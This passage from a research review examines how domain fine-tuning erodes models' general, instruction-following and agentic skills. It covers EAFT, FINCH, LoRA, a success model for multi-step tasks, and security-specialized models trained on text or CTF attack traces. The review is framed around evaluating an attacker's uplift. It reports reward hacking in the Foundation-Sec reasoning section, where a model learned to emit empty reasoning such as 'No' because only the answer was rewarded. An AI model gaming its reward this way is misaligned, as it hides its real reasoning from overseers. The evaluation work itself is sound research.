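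Diao and colleagues call a token in the training text a "confident conflict" when the model gives it a low probability and is confident in a different prediction. In their example, the model expects "ball" but the text has "truncated icosahedron". Text written by people or other models contains a noticeable number of these tokens, while a model's own writing contains few because a model rarely picks a token it considers very unlikely when it is sure of another.

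At the output layer, a training step pushes the training token up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other token down in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01. If one other token has 0.97, the step pushes that token down hard. If 99 other tokens have 0.01 each, the step barely changes any of them. The total push, measured as the length of the gradient at that layer, is only about 40% larger in the first case, but it may matter more that the push falls on a single established preference.

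In a pilot experiment, the researchers ignored tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% on both probability and entropy, and the forgetting nearly disappeared. But such tokens also contain some of what the model has to learn. When the researchers dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the average mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.4 for ordinary SFT. Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), therefore keeps every token and multiplies its loss by its entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the model learns mostly from tokens where its predictions were uncertain.

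The experiment used two four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one trained on medical questions and the other on tool use. The medical model's domain score is its average on three medical tests, and the tool-use model's is its score on BFCL. CLUEWSC is a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Medical: original | After SFT | After EAFT | Tool use: original | After SFT | After EAFT |
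|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain score | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| MMLU | 79.3 | 78.3 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| IFEval | 85.0 | 75.3 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| CLUEWSC | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| General average | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on medical data raised medical skill by one point and lowered general skill by 4.8 points. About two thirds of that loss was in instruction following, where the score fell by almost ten points while MMLU fell by one. An evaluator who checked only MMLU would have seen little change.

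Specializing a model on agentic data to protect its agentic skill can itself cause forgetting. After tool-use training, the model gained 0.9 points on BFCL, but its general average fell by 6.3 points and its instruction following also declined. The general average fell more than after medical training, though the two runs used different versions of the model, so the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable.

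EAFT's own benefit is less certain. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested it on Gemma3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, training each model separately on mathematics and on medicine. In three of the four cases, the model lost more general skill with EAFT than with plain SFT. Gemma's average score on general tests, for example, fell by 6.8 points after medical training with EAFT and by 3.4 with SFT. Only Llama trained on medical data showed the expected benefit, losing 2.1 points with EAFT and 6.5 with SFT. Ki and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used different models, data and general tests. Still, if the cause EAFT targets accounted for nearly all forgetting, EAFT ought to have helped more consistently.

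Diao and colleagues also note that EAFT resists changes the trainer may want. If the original model is confidently wrong about something, EAFT treats the correct answer in the training data as a conflict and suppresses it. An attacker using EAFT to correct a model's errors about a laboratory technique would face this problem.

### Learning rate, and when the loss nearly disappears

The learning rate is a factor in the step formula, so lowering it should reduce the damage from each step. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it often does. Models trained with a small learning rate kept most of their general ability and performed about as well in the new domain as models trained with a larger one. Many reported losses may therefore come from a learning rate that the trainer could have lowered with little effect on performance in the new domain,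 and not be an inevitable result of specialization.

How well a small learning rate works probably depends on the kind of task. The two main datasets covered medical calculations and matching shopping searches to products. Existing open models did poorly on both, but most tokens in the training answers were easy for the model to predict. The model therefore had to learn only a limited number of hard tokens, which small updates can do. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that a small learning rate did not eliminate the loss of general ability in every case, and that no other remedy they tried fully removed the trade-off between general ability and performance on the new task.

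In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same advice using questions about 200 invented authors, whom the model could not have known about. The table gives the percentage of new questions answered correctly and the average change in points on four general tests, including MMLU and IFEval.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | General change | Llama-3-8B: new facts | General change |
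|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small learning rate again protected general skill, but this time the model learned much less. Qwen gained 12 points, compared with 30 under ordinary SFT. Both findings would make sense if a small learning rate is enough to improve an ability the model nearly has but too small to teach it new facts within a normal training run. Whether it is enough for biology or cyber material would then depend on how much of that material the model already knew, which an evaluator can estimate by testing the model before training.

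FINCH, the method in the last row, varies the learning rate during training. Prashant and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the rise in loss on old tasks from a single step is at most

C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L,

where L is the current loss on the training batch and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The reasoning goes in three stages. A step can change the old predictions only in proportion to its length. The length is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. And the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L, because a model whose predictions already fit the examples has little left to correct.

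The bound is therefore loosest at the start, when the material is new and the loss is high. FINCH compensates by making the learning rate η proportional to 1/√L, where L is the loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate quadruples. Ordinary schedules, by contrast, mostly lower the learning rate after a short warm-up. FINCH doesn't change the examples or their weighting, so unfamiliar names and terms still count fully.

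Summed over three kinds of task and two models, the general averages fell by 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. Learning about the invented authors lowered Llama's IFEval score by 21.7 points with ordinary SFT but did not lower it with FINCH. However, even with FINCH, Qwen's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, though less so than with SFT.

The theory gives only an upper limit on the damage, which may be far above the actual damage, and it assumes plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each gradient by its recent size and so weakens the link between a high loss and a large step. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters. Methods also tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. Lin and colleagues reported that their token-weighting method, TALR, consistently beat the alternatives, but when Diao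 and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B with mathematics data, it caused slightly more forgetting than ordinary SFT and less learning. FINCH's near-zero losses are promising, but they come from one laboratory, and other groups have yet to test the method.

These studies establish fairly well that the size of the loss can vary within a single domain. With the same model and the same facts, scores fell by almost ten points or not at all, depending on the learning-rate schedule. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger loss, with general scores falling by an average of 33.2 points after ordinary SFT. If an evaluation reports a loss of general skill without giving the learning rate and length of training, readers can infer little from it about how much skill a more careful attacker's model would lose.

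### Do low-rank adapters protect general skill?

Much of LoRA's reputation for causing little forgetting comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on the study's general tests, and the best-known LoRA configuration, with rank 256, scored 0.617. After supervised training on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and LoRA with rank 64 scored 0.509.

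In mathematics, LoRA's advantage almost disappeared. After continued pretraining, full fine-tuning scored 0.613 and LoRA with rank 256 scored 0.616. After supervised training, they scored 0.559 and 0.567. The study also found that supervised training caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, that code caused more than mathematics, and that forgetting tended to grow with the length of training. The dataset that caused the least forgetting was a collection of mathematical web pages made up mostly of English sentences, which fits the idea that training on familiar-looking text changes a model less.

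*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less. LoRA therefore does not forget less only because it learns less, as the earlier study's title suggested. The 2024 comparison also found that LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning at large learning rates. In those runs, the adapted weight matrices had strong new directions with no counterpart in the original model, called intruder dimensions.

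In newer comparisons, LoRA reduces the loss of general skill but does not prevent it. In the experiment with invented authors, models trained with LoRA learned nearly as many facts as those trained with ordinary SFT, and their general loss was about a quarter smaller on Qwen and two fifths smaller on Llama. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial drop with plain LoRA, and recovered roughly four points by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier abilities. An evaluator who uses LoRA to save on hardware should therefore still test general skill.

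### Short answers and written reasoning

Many domain datasets consist of questions with brief answers: the name of a compound, the letter of an option, a yes or no. Such data can weaken a model's habit of reasoning in writing before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. One can write the probability of an answer a to a question x as

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(a | x, r),

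where r is the reasoning that the model writes first, and may be empty. A training example with a bare answer raises the probability of giving that answer straight away. It does so partly by making empty reasoning more likely, at the expense of every other r. The model may know just as much chemistry as before and simply stop working things out.

Skipping written reasoning matters more for an agent than for a model taking a quiz. An immediate answer to a familiar factual question is often as good as a reasoned one. In a long task, the model uses written reasoning to compare options, interpret error messages and decide what to do next.

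According to Ki and colleagues' summary, Lobo and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a specific task consistently lowered both the accuracy of chain-of-thought reasoning and its faithfulness, meaning how closely the written steps reflect the way the model reached its answer. A loss of faithfulness is especially awkward for evaluators, who often read a model's reasoning to find out why it failed.

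Training on worked solutions does not always prevent this. Ki and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on about 8,000 grade-school mathematics problems with the steps written out, then gave it general tests on which it also reasoned in writing. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 71.7% to 49.4%. Learning to reason through short arithmetic problems evidently did not preserve its ability to reason about other things.

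The loss varied with the amount of training data but did not rise steadily. Training Gemma3-4B on 1,000 of the same problems lowered its MMLU score by 0.3 points, while 2,000 lowered it by 4.6, 4,000 by 1.8 and 8,000 by 5.0. Because neighbouring runs can differ this much, the result from a single fine-tuned model is weak evidence.

Evaluators can easily check whether a specialized model writes out less of its reasoning by counting the tokens that the original and specialized models write before giving an answer or taking an action. If the specialized model writes far fewer, evaluators can supply the opening of a reasoning passage and let the model continue. If its performance recovers, that would show that the decline came mostly from the model no longer writing out its reasoning by default, and an attacker could reverse it with the same prompt.

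## Why knowledge scores can rise while end-to-end success falls

New domain knowledge may help with only one part of a long task, while even a slight weakness in planning hurts performance at every step. How much weakness the model can tolerate depends mostly on the length of the task.

### Knowledge once, reliability at every step

Suppose a task requires some piece of domain knowledge and then n steps in a row. Let k be the chance that the model has the knowledge, and p the chance that it gets any one step right. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the attempt, then

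success = k × pⁿ.

In a hypothetical example, an original model with k = 0.6 and p = 0.97 completes a 20-step task 0.6 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 33% of the time. If fine-tuning raises k to 0.8 but lowers p to 0.94, success falls to 0.8 × 0.94²⁰ ≈ 23%, even though the model's score on a knowledge test would rise by 20 points.

The two models tie when k₂ × p₂ⁿ = k₁ × p₁ⁿ, where 1 marks the original model and 2 the specialized one. Solving for the specialized model's reliability gives the break-even point:

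p₂ = p₁ × (k₁/k₂)^(1/n) = 0.97 × 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.956.

The error rate per step can therefore rise from 3% to about 4.4% before the new knowledge stops making up for it. With the same values of k and p, other task lengths give:

| Steps | Original model succeeds | Specialized model succeeds | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 59% | 0.916 |
| 10 | 44% | 43% | 0.942 |
| 20 | 33% | 23% | 0.956 |
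| 50 | 13% | 4% | 0.964 |

The specialized model does better on tasks of up to nine steps and worse on longer ones. If one evaluator tested both models on short CTF challenges and another tested them on a cyber range, they could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Knowledge can also only help so much, because k cannot exceed 1. At p = 0.94, a model with perfect knowledge would finish the 20-step task 29% of the time, which is still less often than the original model.

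The pⁿ part of the formula has some experimental support. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models all the knowledge they needed in the prompt, which listed words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up one given word and add its number to a running total. This sets k to about 1 and removes any need to plan. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing, and keeping a running total is very different from planning an attack. Still, the experiment shows that models can fail long tasks even when they have all the knowledge they need.

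The factor k may help explain a result that pⁿ alone does not fit. With pⁿ alone, the longest task a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. With k = 0.9, the predicted ratio is a fifth. Tasks of unequal difficulty could produce the same result, though.

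### Where the model is too simple

The formula makes several assumptions that real agents and attackers violate. The next table reruns the 20-step example, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Original model succeeds | Specialized model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 33% | 23% |
| Both models repair half their mistakes | 44% | 44% |
| The specialized model repairs only a fifth | 44% | 30% |
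| Half the tasks are easy and half are hard | 33% | 37% |
| The attacker gets five attempts | 59% | 66% |
| The task needs three separate facts | 12% | 15% |

If a model repairs a share c of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c), where p is its reliability without repairs. When c is 0.5 for both models, they practically tie. But recovering from errors is part of agentic skill, so fine-tuning may damage it too. If c falls to 0.2 in only the specialized model, the gap between the models is wider than in the simple version. METR's researchers read failed runs from an older and a newer model. They found that the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes, so a current model has more of this skill to lose.

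Software around the model can also catch errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) recommends breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent can focus on one at a time and errors are easier to correct. This would also protect a specialized model, making its end-to-end success fall less, provided that someone can divide up the task.

Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. This makes no difference in the simple formula, where the first mistake ends the attempt. In a task that allows repairs, it makes recovery harder and strengthens the reversal. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have the problem. Training on short answers can make a specialized model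 stop reasoning in writing, which might remove that protection, though Sinha and colleagues did not test this.

**Unequal tasks.** *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need for the task fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve that suggested agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a curve cannot establish this. Tasks with constant but unequal failure rates can produce the same shape, since a long task that an agent finishes is probably one of the easier ones.

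The reversal is weaker when tasks differ in difficulty. Lowering p from 0.97 to 0.94 roughly doubles the failure rate at each step, which roughly squares the chance of getting through all the steps. Squaring reduces success only a little on tasks where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In the table, a model with the necessary knowledge gets through the easy tasks 95% of the time and the hard ones 14%. The average is 54%, as in the simple model, but squaring each rate lowers it to 46% rather than 29%.

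An evaluator can estimate this effect before fine-tuning anything. The average of the squared probabilities is also the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed, so running the original model twice on each task gives a rough estimate of how far success would fall if the failure rate doubled. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that repeated runs in METR's data all ended the same way 83% of the time, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. That suggests many tasks are either easy or nearly impossible for a given model, and that the simple formula exaggerates how much a small loss in reliability reduces success.

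**Retries.** Trying again can make up for a careless mistake but not for missing knowledge. With m independent attempts,

success = k × (1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m).

As m grows, this approaches k, which is 60% for the original model and 80% for the specialized one. In the example, the specialized model overtakes the original at the fourth attempt. Retrying is probably the most serious objection to using the reversal as an estimate of risk, because a determined attacker has good reason to try again. The objection is strongest where failures have few consequences and are easy to recognize, as in a CTF. By contrast, a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and a failed experiment may use up weeks of laboratory time. Because repeated runs are similar, retries will also solve fewer tasks than the formula predicts.

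Some tasks fail because of a single missing fact, however well the model plans. If a task needs three independent facts and the chance of knowing each rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of knowing all three, k, rises from 0.22 to 0.51. This gain is large enough to outweigh the loss of reliability. If the original model lacks an essential fact, k is zero, and any specialized model that knows the fact is an improvement. But when an agent can look facts up, k is already high before fine-tuning, so training adds too little to outweigh the loss of reliability.

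A single success rate cannot show whether an agent failed because it lacked knowledge or because it was unreliable. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents that look for ways into computer systems and found that most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded. Some give partial credit for milestones. On PentestEval, which scores each stage of an attack separately, models did worst at deciding what to do next.

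### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

A multiple-choice question is close to a task with n = 1. The model answers in one turn, in a format the prompt specifies, without having to call a tool, read its output or keep track of what it did 30 steps earlier. A fall in p from 0.97 to 0.94 would hardly change the score, and may not apply to these questions at all, because they require few of the skills that p reflects.

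Multiple-choice tests can also overestimate k, because a real task doesn't come with a short list of techniques that includes the right one. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from published CTF solutions and turned each into two questions, one with four options and one without. Five models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 79% and 88% with the options and between 30% and 52% without them. Lucky guesses explain little of this gap, since they would account for about four points of GPT-4o's 88%.

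The open questions were harder, which explains part of the drop. Another model graded the answers strictly, accepting only those that would work without changes, and five student CTF players also did about half as well without the options. The comparison between models is more informative. Llama-3-70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the options, 86.5% to 85.9%, but 15 points lower without them. An evaluator using only the multiple-choice version would have judged the two models equally knowledgeable.

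Earlier studies had found that comparable models solved no more than 30% of actual CTF challenges. Ji and colleagues read the logs and found agents that knew the right technique but could not install a missing software library or debug their own script. One agent correctly saw that it had to factor a large number, but it kept trying to compute the factors itself until time ran out, although it could have looked them up in an online database.

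### CAIBench and the general gap

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of security test. In its tests, models scored about 70% on security knowledge but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in multi-step attack-and-defence scenarios.

These two percentages are not comparable. The attack-and-defence scenarios were 20-minute contests in which two teams of agents defended their own machines and attacked each other's. The 20–40% is the share of machines a team won, and 40–50% of machines ended in ties. With two teams, the average share of wins cannot exceed 50%, however skilled they are.

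CAIBench's other results illustrate the gap better. SecEval and CyberMetric are multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, and alias0 and alias1 are models from Alias Robotics, which also produced CAIBench. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72 | 89 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 78 | 88 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 87 | 28 | 60 |
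| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 88 | 10 | – |

The four models score within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but the best solves three times as many Cybench challenges as the worst. CyberMetric has become too easy to distinguish between them. On SecEval, alias0 beats alias1 by six points, yet it solves less than half as many Cybench challenges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute alias1's advantage to better reasoning and planning. However, they were testing their own company's models and do not present alias0 as a fine-tuned version of alias1.

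GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, general-purpose models that nobody had specialized for security, also do better on knowledge tests than on end-to-end tasks, so this gap is not evidence that fine-tuning caused a loss. A model can score 87% on one test and 28% on another because the second test is harder.

### Do knowledge scores predict agentic scores?

Most comparisons of knowledge and agent scores come from outside cybersecurity and biology, and their results disagree. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general tests, including MMLU, and four agent benchmarks. *AgentVQA* (2026) reports a moderate rank correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean identical rankings) between its own test of agents that work with images and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

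In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions. Using 14 models, they selected questions from 19 inexpensive tests to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, three of them in software engineering. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the actual scores and identified the better of two models about 85% of the time. The 19 tests included IFEval, BFCL and tests of planning as well as MMLU, so the result suggests that inexpensive tests can be informative when they cover the skills that agents use. It does not show that knowledge predicts agentic skill.

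Correlations across so few models can also change substantially as more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for agent safety, found that one measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across twenty.

Even a strong and stable correlation between knowledge and agentic scores would not show how fine-tuning affects agentic skill. The two scores can rise together across models because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at both kinds of task. Domain fine-tuning raises knowledge without the broader training that usually accompanies it, so a formula that predicts agentic scores well for general-purpose models could overestimate the score of a specialized model.

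## Evidence from models specialized in cybersecurity

Tests of general-purpose models can show that knowledge and agentic skill are distinct, but measuring how specialization affects either one requires testing specialized models. Developers have specialized models in cybersecurity in two main ways. Some train on security text, such as vulnerability records, threat reports and manuals, which contains no examples of an agent carrying out a task. Others train on task traces, which consist almost entirely of such examples. A trace records the agent's commands, the output of each command and the agent's next decision until the task ends.

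### Foundation-Sec-8B: training on security text

Foundation AI, a team at the networking company Cisco, has published three reports on its Foundation-Sec-8B models. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Both the original and the new model are base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow requests, so the team put five worked examples in each prompt to show what kind of answer it wanted.

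The specialized model improved on threat intelligence, which the team had emphasized in the training data. Its accuracy at matching a vulnerability report to the type of weakness rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about threats rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. Broader security knowledge did not improve. The model's score on one knowledge test, CyberMetric, stayed at 84.8%, and its score on another, SecBench, fell from 73.5% to 72.3%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs.

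The model's MMLU score fell from 0.617 to 0.593, a loss of about 7% of its score above the 0.25 expected from guessing. This is a net figure, so the model may have newly failed more questions than the drop suggests. The comparison between this model and its parent is the cleanest in the three reports, but it cannot show whether training on security text damages the skills an agent needs, because a base model has little agentic skill to lose and Kassianik and colleagues left out the parts of one benchmark that require consistent instruction following.

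Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, turned the base model into an assistant by training it to follow instructions, and tried not to teach it new security knowledge at this stage. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, trained the same base model to reason in writing before answering, first on about two million examples and then with reinforcement learning. Both teams compared their model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant. Scores are percentages. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

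| Test | 2025: Llama-Instruct | 2025: Foundation-Sec-Instruct | 2026: Llama-Instruct | 2026: Foundation-Sec-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 43.3 |
| MMLU | 67.9 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 72.5 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Matching reports to weaknesses | 55.8 | 69.2 | 53.1 | 75.3 |
| SecBench | 72.3 | 68.5 | 74.9 | 72.5 |

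Llama-Instruct's IFEval score differs by seven points between the two reports. The teams used different test software, so each score can be meaningfully compared only with the other score from the same year. The gap between two models can also change with the test settings. Foundation-Sec-Instruct trailed Llama-Instruct by 7.7 points on MMLU in the 2025 tests, but by 3.8 points when Yang and colleagues retested the pair.

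Meta and Cisco started from the same base model but used different instruction training, so the gaps between Llama-Instruct and the Cisco assistants reflect that difference as well as the security text. The 2025 results do show that a model trained on a lot of security text can still learn to follow instructions. Foundation-Sec-Instruct scored two points higher than Llama-Instruct on IFEval, probably because instruction training came last and no later training weakened its effect.

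The reasoning version scored 2.5 points below Llama-Instruct on IFEval. Yang and colleagues give an error of about two points for each score, so this gap could be noise. It also scored 4.6 points lower on MATH, where the errors are only 0.7 points, so that gap is too large to be noise. The drop on MATH is a little surprising because mathematics and code made up about a third of the supervised training examples. But the reasoning version did better on BIG-Bench Hard, and it scored 60.5% to Llama-Instruct's 49.6% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. These results do not look like a general decline in reasoning.

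Yang and colleagues ran into one failure that would have mattered a great deal for an agent. During RL, the model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, at times writing just "No" where the reasoning should have been, because the reward depended only on the final answer. The team could easily have released a model with this flaw if they had checked only answer accuracy. They fixed it by penalizing missing, very short or repetitive reasoning.

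Formatting alone can greatly change a model's score. DeepHat-v1-7B, a rival security model, scored 0.808 on predicting the severity of vulnerabilities in the 2025 tests but 0.045 in the 2026 tests (a perfect score is 1), although its security knowledge had not changed. The 2026 tests required the answer on the last line of the reply, and Yang and colleagues explain that DeepHat often did not follow this instruction. It is unclear whether specialization made DeepHat worse at following such instructions, because neither team tested the model it was developed from.

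### Primus: instruction following lost and partly regained

Trend Micro's Primus models provide better evidence of forgetting because their developers began with a model that already followed instructions. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (*PRIMUS*, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes over roughly 2.8 billion tokens of text. The resulting model, Primus-Base, tended to continue the user's text instead of doing what the user asked, because the plain documents had given it practice only in continuing text.

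Yu and colleagues tried to restore the lost behaviour with 835 examples, about 60% of them security tasks and the rest general conversations. They measured the result with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. The resulting model scored 7.91, below the original's 8.35. They then merged its weights with the original's, weighting the original at 25%, and the score rose to 8.29.

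The merge barely reduced performance on the team's own security tests. Accuracy at matching vulnerability reports to weaknesses fell from 66.6% to 66.2%, and the error in predicting severity grew by less than 1%, while results on several other security tests improved slightly. The team chose the 25% share by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best combined score on these same tests, so the results look a little better than they would on new tests.

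Yu and colleagues report that the original training improved security performance by 15.88%, but this figure is the increase in a sum of seven scores. About half of the increase came from the severity task, whose score is an average error. The other six tests improved by about three percentage points on average.

Weerawardhena and colleagues later tested both Primus models alongside the original, which allows a before-and-after comparison. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. All figures are percentages.

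| Test | Original model | Primus-Base | Primus-Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.1 | 68.6 | 73.8 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| MMLU | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Matching reports to weaknesses | 55.8 | 63.9 | 66.6 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 61.7 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| SecEval | 85.5 | 84.1 | 84.9 |

Training on security text lowered scores for instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH) by about ten points each, but MMLU by only three. MMLU also showed little of the damage to the medical model that Diao and colleagues trained. The repair and the merge together recovered about half of the loss on IFEval and MATH. On MT-Bench, however, the merged model scored only 0.06 points below the original. A grader judging whether a reply is helpful may overlook a missed formatting instruction, but IFEval's checking program counts it as a failure,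 and software that requires a valid tool call will reject a malformed one.

The Cisco team was testing a competitor's product, so its results warrant some caution. Yang and colleagues later used different test software and found that Primus-Merged scored 5.7 points below the original model on IFEval and 8.1 points below it on MATH. This supports the Cisco team's findings, though Yang and colleagues also work for Cisco.

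Even some of the gain in security knowledge seems to depend on the prompt. Yu and colleagues tested how well Primus-Merged names the attack techniques in a threat description. With five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0.34, up from the original model's 0.27. On the same test, Yang and colleagues gave a written instruction about the form of the answer, and Primus-Merged scored 0.06, below the original model's 0.13. The test has just 60 items and the prompts differed in other ways, so the reversal is only suggestive. But it is what one would expect if the model had learned more about attack techniques and become worse at following written instructions.

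Primus-Merged's problem does not seem to be that it writes too little reasoning. On questions from a security certification exam, it wrote an average of 242 tokens before answering, compared with 280 for the original model, and it answered more questions correctly (76.0% compared with 72.9%). However, these are single-turn questions, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model would keep reasoning through a long task.

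### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo: training on task traces

Traces of successful attacks on CTF challenges are scarce because organizers usually take the vulnerable systems offline after a competition. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated such traces using 6,188 write-ups in which human players explained how they had solved a challenge. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the competitor and saw only the challenge. A second copy played the computer, inventing plausible output for every command. This second copy had the write-up and could give a small hint when the competitor was stuck. The researchers kept only runs that ended with the correct flag and passed format checks, and trained Qwen3 models on 9,464 of them.

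*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second project by the same team, replaced the simulation with working systems. The team set up 658 old challenges in isolated containers and had two stronger open-weight models attempt them, which yielded 486 traces for training. In both projects, the researchers tested the trained models on 91 high-school-level challenges from InterCode-CTF, 192 university-level challenges from NYU CTF Bench and the 40 challenges in Cybench. The figures are the percentages of challenges solved.

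| Model | Training traces | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 41.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 53.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 60.4 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 71.4 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
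| | 486 (CTF-Dojo) | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| | 9,464 (Cyber-Zero) | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

Every score rose after fine-tuning. The largest model solved 71 challenges before training, 103 after training on CTF-Dojo and 108 after training on Cyber-Zero. Domain fine-tuning therefore does not have to lower end-to-end success, at least when the training data consists of whole tasks. CTF-Dojo also used little data. Each of its 486 traces has at most 32,768 tokens, so together they contain at most 16 million, about 0.3% of the text used to train Foundation-Sec-8B.

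Very small sets of traces did not always help. With 100 CTF-Dojo traces, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8%, solving one fewer challenge than it did with no traces. After the model was trained on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, its InterCode-CTF score fell from 60.4% to 58.2%, a difference of two challenges. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

The 14-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of the NYU challenges after training on one simulated trace per write-up and 9.9% after training on three. Zhuo and colleagues think the extra traces of the same challenge exposed the model to more ways of noticing and repairing a mistake. The trained model also outperformed the untrained one when given retries, up to the five attempts the team allowed, so training did more than make a lucky success come sooner.

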